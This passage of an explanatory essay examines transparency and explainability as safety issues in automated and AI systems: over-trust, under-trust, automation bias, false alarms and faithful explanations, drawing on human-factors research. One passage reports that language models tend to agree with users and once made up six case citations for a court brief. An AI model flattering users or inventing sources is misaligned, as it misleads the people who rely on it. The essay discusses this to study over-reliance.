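# Transparency and explainability as a safety problem in highly automated systems: over-trust, under-trust and missed bias

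## What do transparency and explainability mean, and why does opacity affect several hazards at once?

Transparency and explainability are properties of an automated system that let people find out what it is doing, how reliable it is and why it produced a given output. They matter for safety because highly automated systems rarely run without people. A pilot monitors an autopilot, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, and a bank employee signs off on a credit score. Each of them needs information about the machine to judge its output. The discipline that mainly studies such arrangements is human factors, also called ergonomics, which is concerned with how people and the other parts of a working system interact.

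A system is opaque when its users cannot find out its state, reasoning or limits. Opacity contributes to four hazards. People may accept the system's errors, reject its correct outputs, overlook errors that fall mostly on one group, or fail to take over in time when the system breaks down. One missing piece of information can produce all four, even though accepting too much and rejecting too much seem to need opposite cures, and bias seems to be a question of fairness rather than safety.

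### Display transparency and explainability

"Transparency" can mean how openly an organisation works, where a system's data came from, or whether outsiders can inspect its algorithm. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of research on people working with AI, largely with military uses in mind, concentrates on what the person supervising a system needs in order to understand and predict it. It divides this into two components.

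Display transparency means showing the user in real time what the system is doing, what it will do next and how reliable it is now. Explainability is the system's ability to give the reasons behind an output, usually afterwards. On a ship under automatic steering, a bridge screen provides display transparency if it shows the planned turn and warns that the position signal has weakened. The system is explainable if the officer can find out the next morning why the ship turned at three o'clock.

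Transparency and explainability overlap more than their definitions suggest, since a doctor may well read the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it. In practice, the difference depends mostly on how much time people have. The committee states as its opinion that people making fast decisions will depend on the real-time display, while explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion. When there is time to read, both can affect the decision at hand. The committee also cites an opposing view, that operators under pressure will have no attention to spare for real-time displays and so need to get the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing.

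An explanation can also be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output. A system can give a correct answer but misdescribe how it got there, or give a reasonable-sounding explanation for an incorrect answer.

### What the user has to keep in mind

Display transparency supports what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defined the term in 1988 as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting their state in the near future. The National Academies committee uses her definition. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), a white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), gives the example of an anaesthetist who sees a patient's heart rate and oxygen level, works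 out why they have suddenly changed, and anticipates how the patient will respond to a particular dose.

A mental model is the user's working idea of how a system behaves and where it fails. It persists from one situation to the next and guides where the user looks and what they expect. A driver who believes that her lane-keeping system can handle roadworks will not look up for them. Explanations can, in principle, correct such beliefs. There is more to correct with AI than with older automation, because a system that has learned from data contains no readable list of rules, and its behaviour may change with further learning or an update that the user never notices.

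A supervisor who no longer follows a task closely enough to take it over is out of the loop. CIEHF describes one way this happens in a hospital, where the AI processes the primary information and the clinician receives a recommendation that summarises it without the context. People whose only job is to supervise also turn to other tasks, or have so little to do that they stop following events. Better displays address the missing context, and experiments reviewed by the National Academies committee suggest that they help, but they help less when the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

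### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and reliance is what the person does with its output. Researchers measure trust by asking people questions and reliance by observing their behaviour. Over-trust leads to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and under-trust leads to under-reliance, which means rejecting correct ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

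People's use of automation often doesn't match their trust in it. The speaker in a slide presentation published by the National Academies noted that people use automation they distrust when a heavy workload or a company rule leaves them little choice, and ignore automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

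Trust predicts reliance, but the connection can be loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425. In the study's statistical model, the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with the AI. A designer who had only the questionnaire results would know rather little about who was going to accept the AI's advice, and would not know whether they were right to accept it. Distrust can also lead people to act reasonably, as with one participant who distrusted the system and explained that he or she "had to check what it claimed".

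Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Discernment is the rate at which a person accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of correct outputs and 85% of wrong ones relies heavily on the system but has a discernment of only five percentage points.

### Four outcomes of taking advice

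To tell whether advice changed a decision, an experimenter must know what the person would have decided alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 participants judged from a list of symptoms whether a fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. The scheme for scoring these decisions, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, has four outcomes.

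| First decision | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changes the decision | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes the decision | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Both equal 1 for an ideal user. Both are needed to describe a user, because someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance but 0 on relative self-reliance.

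This measure excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. As von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched a decision already made. "Over-reliance" is therefore narrower here than in its plain sense of accepting a wrong output, and the difference can be large. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice 100 times (the numbers are invented). In 30 cases the user had already made the same mistake and keeps that answer. In the other 70 the user was right at first, then switches to the wrong answer 20 times and keeps the right one 50 times. The user over-relied in 50 of 100 cases, or 50%, under the plain definition, but in 20 of 70, or 29%, under the narrow one.

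Researchers have not settled on either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the wide sense, ten used Schemmer's scheme and two used another. Twenty of the experiments asked for a decision before showing the advice, and twenty used lay participants. Asking for a decision first is the cleanest way to measure reliance, but it is somewhat artificial because many people at work see the recommendation straight away and never form a separate opinion first.

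### From Bainbridge's ironies to Endsley's

The argument that automation can make a supervisor's job harder is much older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who try to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the process and taking over when something goes wrong, and she argued that automation undermines a person's capacity to do either.

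Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has been monitoring a machine may now control the process like a beginner, making it swing around the target instead of moving it to a new level with a few smooth actions. Taking over also requires understanding what the process is doing, which an operator responding to an alarm has little time to work out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

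Monitoring is also hard. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control.

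Bainbridge saw a logical problem beneath these practical ones. Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time whether it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers had found inadequate. She called this "an impossible task". She concluded that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to reach its decisions by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement starts. She was asking for what researchers now call explainability.

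Bainbridge's paper became one of the most cited in its field. An anniversary editorial, *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, counted 2,826 citations on Google Scholar after forty years. The argument also became part of professional guidance. CIEHF's *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022), a white paper for decision-makers with little background in the subject, sets out nine principles. One is that communication should keep the human in the loop and aware of the situation at all times, which amounts to display transparency. Another is that the people who support the automation should understand what it is doing and why, so that there are "no automation surprises". In the same list, CIEHF warns against assuming that people can monitor a system and intervene effectively after long periods with little to do, which is close to Bainbridge's own wording of the problem.

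Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that the problems Bainbridge identified also apply to AI and that learning systems add five ironies of their own. First, AI is still not that intelligent, so people have to stay involved. Second, the more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it. Third, the more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. Fourth, as it grows more intelligent it becomes more obscure, and people find it harder to determine its limits and biases and when to use it. Fifth, the more naturally it communicates, the less people can tell how trustworthy it is.

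Her judgement that AI is "not that intelligent" was about the software of early 2023, including the first versions of ChatGPT, and it quickly became outdated. The rest of her argument does not depend on it. Under the other four ironies, a person's position gets worse as the system gets better, so progress in AI makes these problems worse as long as a person remains responsible for the result.

People who notice that they have lost track of a situation normally compensate by becoming cautious and looking for more information. But they often don't notice. Endsley cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's actual situation awareness and their estimate of it. A capable system thus lowers its supervisor's awareness while providing few occasions to discover this. In Endsley's account, bias can also go unnoticed. Limited or skewed training data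 make a system less accurate for some cases, but its developers may not know which, and its users know less than the developers. Users then take the system's recommendation as a starting point and look for evidence around it, so the system's bias and their own can add up. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley acknowledged that some biases are easy to see, such as when an image generator often draws a man when asked for a doctor. She worries about advanced systems whose biases are not visible in this way.

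The older part of this argument, about automation before AI, has a good deal of direct evidence behind it, much of it from aviation. Endsley cites a 1999 review by Funk and colleagues that put poor understanding of automation and poor transparency of its behaviour among the biggest factors in accidents and incidents involving automation. In 2023, the claim that AI makes matters worse rested more on inference from how learning systems work than on direct evidence. Opacity also doesn't explain every problem on Bainbridge's list. Decayed skill and boredom would still be problems for the supervisor of a perfectly transparent machine. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or else the operators switched the process to manual, and she connected this with the importance of skill to the operators.

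### One missing fact, four hazards

An invented example illustrates the shared cause. An AI decides 1,000 cases. It is right 95% of the time on 800 cases of a common type, but only 70% of the time on the other 200. Its user, working alone, is right 80% of the time on both types. The table shows the errors from different ways of using the system.

| What the user does | Errors in 800 common cases | Errors in 200 weak cases | Overall accuracy |
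|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| Rejects everything and decides alone | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Accepts common cases, decides weak ones alone | 40 | 40 | 92% |
| Mistakes 200 common cases for the weak ones | 70 | 60 | 87% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance can come from the same gap in a user's knowledge. A user who knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time, and not which type of case it handles badly, does best to accept every answer. That still lets through 60 errors in the weak cases, 20 more than the user would have made alone. If the user runs into several of those errors in the first week and cannot see that they belong to one type of case, the user may decide that the system is poor in general and stop using it, and accuracy then falls to 80%.

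Adjusting the level of trust does not close that gap. A user who accepts a random half of the outputs gets 85%, and no random share gives more than 90%. Only a user who knows which kinds of cases the system is weak on can gain the last two percentage points. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both give a discernment of zero, since the user treats right and wrong outputs alike. A user who accepts the AI's answer only in common cases takes 760 of its 900 right outputs and 40 of its 100 wrong ones, a discernment of about 44 percentage points. The 40 errors remain because this user knows where the system is weak but not which individual answers are wrong.

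In the bottom row of the table, a user with a false mental model overrides the AI in 200 common cases and trusts it in the cases where it is weak. This user scores 87%, lower than the user who knew nothing and accepted everything. An unfaithful explanation could create such a false mental model.

If the fifth of cases where the AI is weak all come from one social group, the same missing information also hides algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people or cases. If the user accepts every AI output, the error rate is 30% for that group and 5% for everyone else, but the overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show this difference. Telling the user where the AI is weak could lower the group's error rate to 20%, which is still four times the rate for everyone else. This bias can occur even if the system doesn't use a protected feature such as sex or race,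 because it may use a proxy feature, another input that is correlated with the protected one and stands in for it.

The weak fifth could also be a stretch of time, such as the minutes when heavy rain interferes with an automated vehicle's sensors. The supervisor then needs to know that the weak period is coming, early enough to be ready to take over. The example has so far assumed that the user is as accurate in the weak cases as in any other, an assumption Bainbridge challenged. If lack of practice and a late warning cut the user's accuracy there from 80% to 65%, taking over gives 89% overall, slightly worse than leaving the machine in control. With these numbers, a takeover improves overall accuracy only if the user's accuracy in the weak cases stays above 70%.

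All of this assumes that somebody knows where the weak fifth lies. Endsley warns that even the developers may not, in which case they have to measure the system's accuracy separately for different kinds of cases before any display or explanation can include that information.

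## Why does an opaque system attract both too much trust and too little?

A user who does not know which cases an AI system handles badly still has to accept or reject each output. Without access to the system's reasoning, people rely on its track record, their colleagues' opinions of it, how confident its outputs sound, and its most recent mistake. These cues carry some information about the system in general but little about the output being judged, and they can raise trust as easily as lower it.

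### What people go by instead

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, divides the information people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use.

People can take in this information by three routes. On the analytic route, a person reasons from evidence to an estimate of how well the system will do. On the analogical route, the person trusts the system as they would others in its category, or goes by its reputation. Most people who cross a bridge, for example, know nothing about the engineer who designed it, but trust the profession's training and regulation. On the affective route, the person responds emotionally, gaining confidence when the system does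 what they expected and becoming uneasy when it doesn't. Lee and See think that people do rather little of the careful calculation the analytic route requires, and that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

Users of an opaque system can't see how it works, so their trust has to rest mainly on its record and reputation. Lee and See cite research on trust between people, which found that trust was volatile when it had only one basis and stable when it had several. If this also applies to machines, opacity makes trust less stable, so a run of successes can raise it too far and a single failure can lower it too far. It may not apply, because Lee and See warn against simply transferring findings about people to machines, which have no intentions and don't know that anyone trusts them.

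A system's track record is the most reliable cue available, but users seldom have enough of it. An AI that errs in one case out of ten will get its first ten cases right about 35% of the time, and one that errs in a quarter of cases will do so about 6% of the time. When failures are rare, users learn little even from long experience. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes failures so rare that the typical user never meets one. If a system fails once in a thousand uses, someone who has used it 500 times still has a 61% chance of never having seen it fail.

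A machine's reputation can change how people respond to it, even when the machine stays the same. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted this.

An operator's feelings about a system can depend on cues that have nothing to do with its accuracy. Lee and See quote a boiler operator whom Shoshana Zuboff interviewed for a 1988 book on the computerisation of work. He had judged the boiler by its sound and the furnace by the colour of its fire, but he could not hear or see them from the new control room. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," he told her. His unease was reasonable, since he had lost his own means of checking the process, but he would have felt the same whether the controller was good or bad.

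According to Lee and See, trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, and a bad start keeps trust lower even after reliability improves. A fault has its largest effect immediately, and the effect then fades roughly exponentially. In experiments with a simulated plant, an equation with this kind of inertia accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automatic control. Trust may also collapse below a certain level of reliability, but the estimates that Lee and See collected range from 60% to 90%, so designers can't take a safe figure from them.

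### How small differences in trust grow

Trust affects what a person learns about a system. An operator who distrusts an automatic controller runs the process by hand, so never sees the controller succeed. Another operator trusts it, uses it and checks it less often, so some of its faults go unnoticed and trust continues to grow. Lee and See argue that two people with slightly different first impressions can end up at opposite extremes, one using fully automatic control and the other fully manual control.

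The strength of this loop depends on the type of automation. If software highlights possible targets in a picture, the operator can see how well it does without acting on the highlights. With a controller that runs a pump, the operator can see how well it does only while it is running the pump. This may partly explain why, in a 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable. A screen showing what the controller would have done could, in principle, let a doubtful operator learn about it without handing over the pump.

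The operator's self-confidence also matters. People with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tend to prefer manual control. In a 1997 study of a navigation aid for drivers, errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In a 1993 experiment, the automation copied the participant's own behaviour and performed exactly as well, yet people were still more confident in themselves. Opacity can't explain that result, since no property of the machine could have made it the worse choice.

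### Automation bias and complacency

Over-trust can lead to automation bias and to what Wickens calls complacency, in which the person stops looking at the process and doesn't notice when the automation fails. Complacency depends heavily on what else the person has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people who had several tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable system were poor at detecting its failures, but in a 1989 study, people who only had to monitor detected almost all failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults gave the same results as the 1993 study.

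Neville Moray argued, in work that Lee and See cite, that a missed failure does not prove over-trust, because a busy operator may be right to check a reliable machine only occasionally. Checking takes attention from other tasks, so the operator has to weigh it against the chance of a failure, and will miss some failures even when using attention as well as possible. This argument depends on the operator knowing roughly how often the machine fails, which users of an opaque system often do not know.

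*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on automation bias in radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they took to be an AI system, but the experimenters had fixed its suggestions in advance. The radiologists assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard breast-imaging scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

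| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience mattered only when it was wrong. Even then, radiologists with more than 15 years of practice chose the wrong category more often than the right one on average. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the sham AI when it suggested a higher category than the true one.

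The experiment had no condition in which the radiologists worked alone, so the gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If, for illustration, they would have scored 60% unaided, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones removed 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient was affected when a reader made a mistake. Every participant saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that good start affected the results.

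The study also does not show what role opacity played. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the interface displayed a heatmap of the supposed AI's results, which could be turned off. The sham system was therefore not wholly opaque, and the study did not compare it with a more or less transparent version. Dratsch and colleagues established that a wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced readers, but not that readers would have resisted it if they had known more about how the system worked.

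Software can also mislead by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, adds that the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is closer to complacency than to automation bias, because the readers had no wrong mark to follow. An unmarked area looks the same whether the software rated cancer very unlikely or almost likely enough to mark. Showing readers the difference might help them see where to look again, but the study did not test such a display. It was also small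 and used a test set with an unusually large number of errors.

People also accept bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians were given the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice when unsure.

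Following a system's advice also often improves results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with 105,934 women, radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Any attempt to make radiologists more sceptical of the AI has to avoid missing those extra cancers.

### Fluent answers from language models

People judge a language model's reliability partly by its wording. A colleague who is unsure often hesitates or speaks vaguely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current models tend to answer in confident, fluent prose whether or not they are right, and that users mistake this fluency for reliability. Citations and an orderly structure strengthen the effect because people expect them from an expert. In Lee and See's terms, users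 reasoning analogically place the model in the wrong category.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two further problems. Models tend to agree with the user, so an answer can seem convincing because it repeats what the user already believed. Models also answer questions on almost any subject, which makes them seem generally competent and hides how much their accuracy varies between subjects. A user who has had good answers about grammar may then trust the model on case law. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an incident in which lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a model had made up.

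Their evidence for how common over-reliance is comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents, and counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. The database can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance, because cases of under-reliance, such as a doctor ignoring a correct answer, usually don't get into the news the way a made-up court case does.

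Trials with physicians suggest that people trust opaque systems both too much and too little. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation that Goh and colleagues offer for the small gain is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Another is clumsy prompting. The trial did not test either explanation.

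Another trial, which had the opposite result, gave 44 physicians access to a language model. One group's version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The physicians in that group reasoned less accurately than those with the unaltered version, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Neither trial varied how much the physicians could find out about the model's reasoning, but in both, checking a suggested diagnosis properly meant repeating much of the diagnostic work. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more in mammography, where a reader can just inspect the marked spot.

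### Aversion after a visible mistake

The classic experiments on under-trust are about forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) started from earlier research showing that statistical algorithms forecast more accurately than humans do. People often choose the human forecaster anyway. Participants had to decide whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future predictions or a person's. Some had first watched the algorithm make forecasts.

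*Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants who had seen an algorithm perform were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. Seeing it make mistakes reduced their confidence, and people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Expectations may explain part of this. Lee and See mention work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues suggesting that people who start out expecting automation to be perfect stop using it when they discover that it isn't. Few people expect a human forecaster to be perfect. The findings described here don't show whether opacity also contributes, because Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw the algorithm's results, and none of the findings compare an algorithm that people could inspect with one they couldn't. Opacity could matter because an observer can usually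 think of a reason for a person's mistake, such as haste or bad luck, while an unexplained mistake by an algorithm might mean anything. But the participants who lost confidence had watched the algorithm perform, so they knew more about it than those who hadn't. Being open about a system's record can therefore reduce the use of a good system if the record includes errors and the user has nothing to compare them with.

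Aversion does harm outside the laboratory too, though the harm is hard to measure. The follow-up paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. But firms that use algorithms may be better at forecasting for other reasons.

In the mammography and forecasting experiments, people followed bad advice about mammograms but turned down good advice about forecasts. A likely reason is that only the forecasting errors were visible. Anyone can see that a forecast was wrong once the outcome is known, but a radiologist may not learn for months or years that a suggested category was wrong. Users trust a system too much when they don't see its errors, and may trust it too little once they do. An opaque system makes both more likely, because its users have trouble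 recognising an error when it happens and, when one comes to light, can't tell whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern.

### Why most alarms can be false

Systems that detect rare events have a further problem, which follows from arithmetic. In an invented example, a system checks 10,000 cases, 1% of which contain the event. It detects 90% of the events (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases without one.

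| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 95% of all cases correctly, but only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are true. About 19% of users will see ten false alarms before they see a true one. People usually respond by ignoring the alarm or switching it off, which Wickens calls the "cry wolf" effect.

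Whether users are wrong to ignore alarms depends on how the burden of a check compares with the harm of missing an event. An alarm raises the probability of an event from 1% to about 15%. If a check always finds an event that is there, checking every alarm is worthwhile as long as the harm of a missed event is more than about 6.5 times the burden of a check. Most medical and industrial alarms should easily meet that condition. Yet a user who ignores every alarm will be right 85% of the time, and may take this as proof of good judgement. When the system raises no alarm, users have strong reason to trust it, because only about one such case in 940 contains an event.

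People are bad at this calculation even when they know the numbers. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which physicians were asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill, and gave the test's sensitivity instead. Staff at a hospital that buys a system with 90% sensitivity may expect nine out of ten alarms to be true, and will then think the system is broken when fewer are.

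The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a real example. An external evaluation published in 2021 found that, across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were true. Sepsis occurred in roughly 6.6% of those hospitalisations, so its rarity explains some of the false alerts, but the model was also poor. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can hardly tell these two causes apart, yet the doctor should keep checking alerts if the cause is rarity, whereas the hospital should replace the model if it is poor.

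The false-alarm problem would exist even in a perfectly transparent system, because it follows from the error rates and the rarity of the event. The designers of the invented system could raise the alarm threshold so that it catches 70% of events and gives false alarms in only 1% of the other cases. Then 41% of alarms would be true, but the system would miss 20 more events. Transparency could help by letting users dismiss false alarms. If each alarm came with the reading that triggered it, and this let the user dismiss four out of five false alarms at a glance, 48% of the remaining alarms would be true and none of the 90 detected events would be lost, assuming the user never dismissed a true alarm by mistake.

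### Too little and too much reliance at once

A system can err mostly in one direction without its users knowing. One common cause is class imbalance, where some possible answers are rare in the training data. A model trained on such data tends to favour the common answers. Von Felten and colleagues designed their diagnosis experiment, which used colds, influenza and dengue fever, to test how this tendency affects users' reliance on the system.

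Each participant worked with two AI models. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. Von Felten and colleagues selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model so that participants would see the same accuracy from both. They did not tell participants about the imbalance because users rarely have such information in practice.

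Participants made far less use of the unbalanced model's correct advice, and their relative AI reliance averaged 0.12, down from 0.55 with the balanced model. They also resisted its wrong advice more often, which raised relative self-reliance from 0.58 to 0.75. Of the 46 participants with the unbalanced model, 39 mostly ignored the advice and none scored above chance on both measures, compared with 20 who did with the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as a form of algorithm aversion, in which people noticed that the errors were systematic and gave up on the model altogether, although half of its advice was still right.

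Participants rejected most of the model's correct advice, yet its bias towards dengue still affected them. Advice from the unbalanced model doubled the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the change that the balanced model's advice produced. Over the trials, participants also began to choose dengue more often before seeing any advice. Measuring reliance only after the advice appears would miss this shift, because it shows up in what looks like the person's own judgement.

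A weakness in the experiment probably exaggerates the under-reliance. Its instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases reported, but dengue was common in the test cases. A participant who refused to believe that yet another case was dengue was using this information sensibly, even though the scoring sometimes counted it as a mistake. Half of all the advice was also wrong, a much higher error rate than most people would tolerate in a real product.

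Still, unlike the other experiments, this one separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of the error pattern. Accuracy was equal in both conditions, so the difference in reliance must come from the pattern of the errors. No participant was told about the imbalance, so it is unknown whether telling them would have helped.

### Does knowing why a system errs restore the right amount of trust?

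*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports an early set of three experiments that changed what users knew about the causes of error. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at pictures of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. This fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found twelve years later.

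The exception was students who had been told why the aid might err. They trusted it and relied on it more. This is better evidence about opacity than the mammography or forecasting experiments, because the experimenters supplied the information and it changed how people reacted to errors. It supports the idea that a mistake damages trust more when it has no apparent cause.

But Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased reliance even when the aid did not deserve it. A plausible reason for errors can excuse a bad aid as easily as a good one. Users can't learn from it how often the aid errs, and it helps them with a particular picture only if they can see whether the reason applies there. If people accept more right outputs and more wrong ones in equal measure, they are no better at telling the two apart. Relying more on the aid then improves their results only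 if the aid is more accurate than they are.

Lee and See distinguish three properties of appropriate trust. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or just to the system as a whole. An explanation that makes users more forgiving in general may improve calibration for a good aid but will worsen it for a bad one, and it does not make trust more specific in either case.

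Older experiments in simulated plants suggest that people can trust some parts of a system and not others when they can see what has failed. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. In a 1994 study, people continued to use faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These operators could trace a problem to a particular pump and learn to work around it. Someone using a diagnostic AI or a chatbot usually sees a single stream of answers, with nothing to show which ones come from the part that is failing.

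## How are explanations made, and do they report what the system did?

The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments learned why their aid might err in general, but not why it had given a particular answer. Most explanation methods try to supply that reason, which a user could check against the case at hand. The check helps only if the explanation gives the system's actual reason. A few methods guarantee this by construction, but most only approximate the reason. Researchers found that some popular methods gave nearly the same explanation for a trained system as for one that had learned nothing.

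### An invented loan decision

Suppose a bank trained a model on its loan officers' past decisions (the example and its numbers are invented). The model has three inputs: the applicant's income, the size of the loan, and whether the applicant attended a certain university. It adds a number for each input to a fixed starting value, the intercept, and converts the sum s into a probability of approval with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). The bank grants the loan if the probability is above 50%.

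| Term | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| Intercept | +0.2 |
| Income | +0.9 |
| Loan size | −0.6 |
| University | −0.8 |
| Sum | −0.3 |

A sum of −0.3 gives a probability of 43%, so the bank refuses the loan. Without the university term, the sum would be 0.5 and the probability 62%, which is enough for approval. The applicant can check this with a calculator, and the explanation is perfectly faithful because the four numbers are the whole computation.

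The explanation still leaves out why the university counts. The loan officers may have had good evidence that its graduates default more often, or they may just have disliked the place. Perhaps only a dozen graduates applied, nearly all with poor credit histories that the model does not take into account. The university may also be a proxy for ethnic background. The bank should react differently in each case, but the explanation is identical in all of them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and the table explains only how the model works. A faithful explanation therefore does not show that the decision was good.

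### Models that people can read

The loan model is readable, meaning a person can follow its whole computation. Short lists of rules, small decision trees and scoring systems that add up points are readable too. Rudin gives the example of a rule list from American criminal justice that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

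These rules look like something a police officer might have scribbled down, but an algorithm found them in data from Florida. It searched for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

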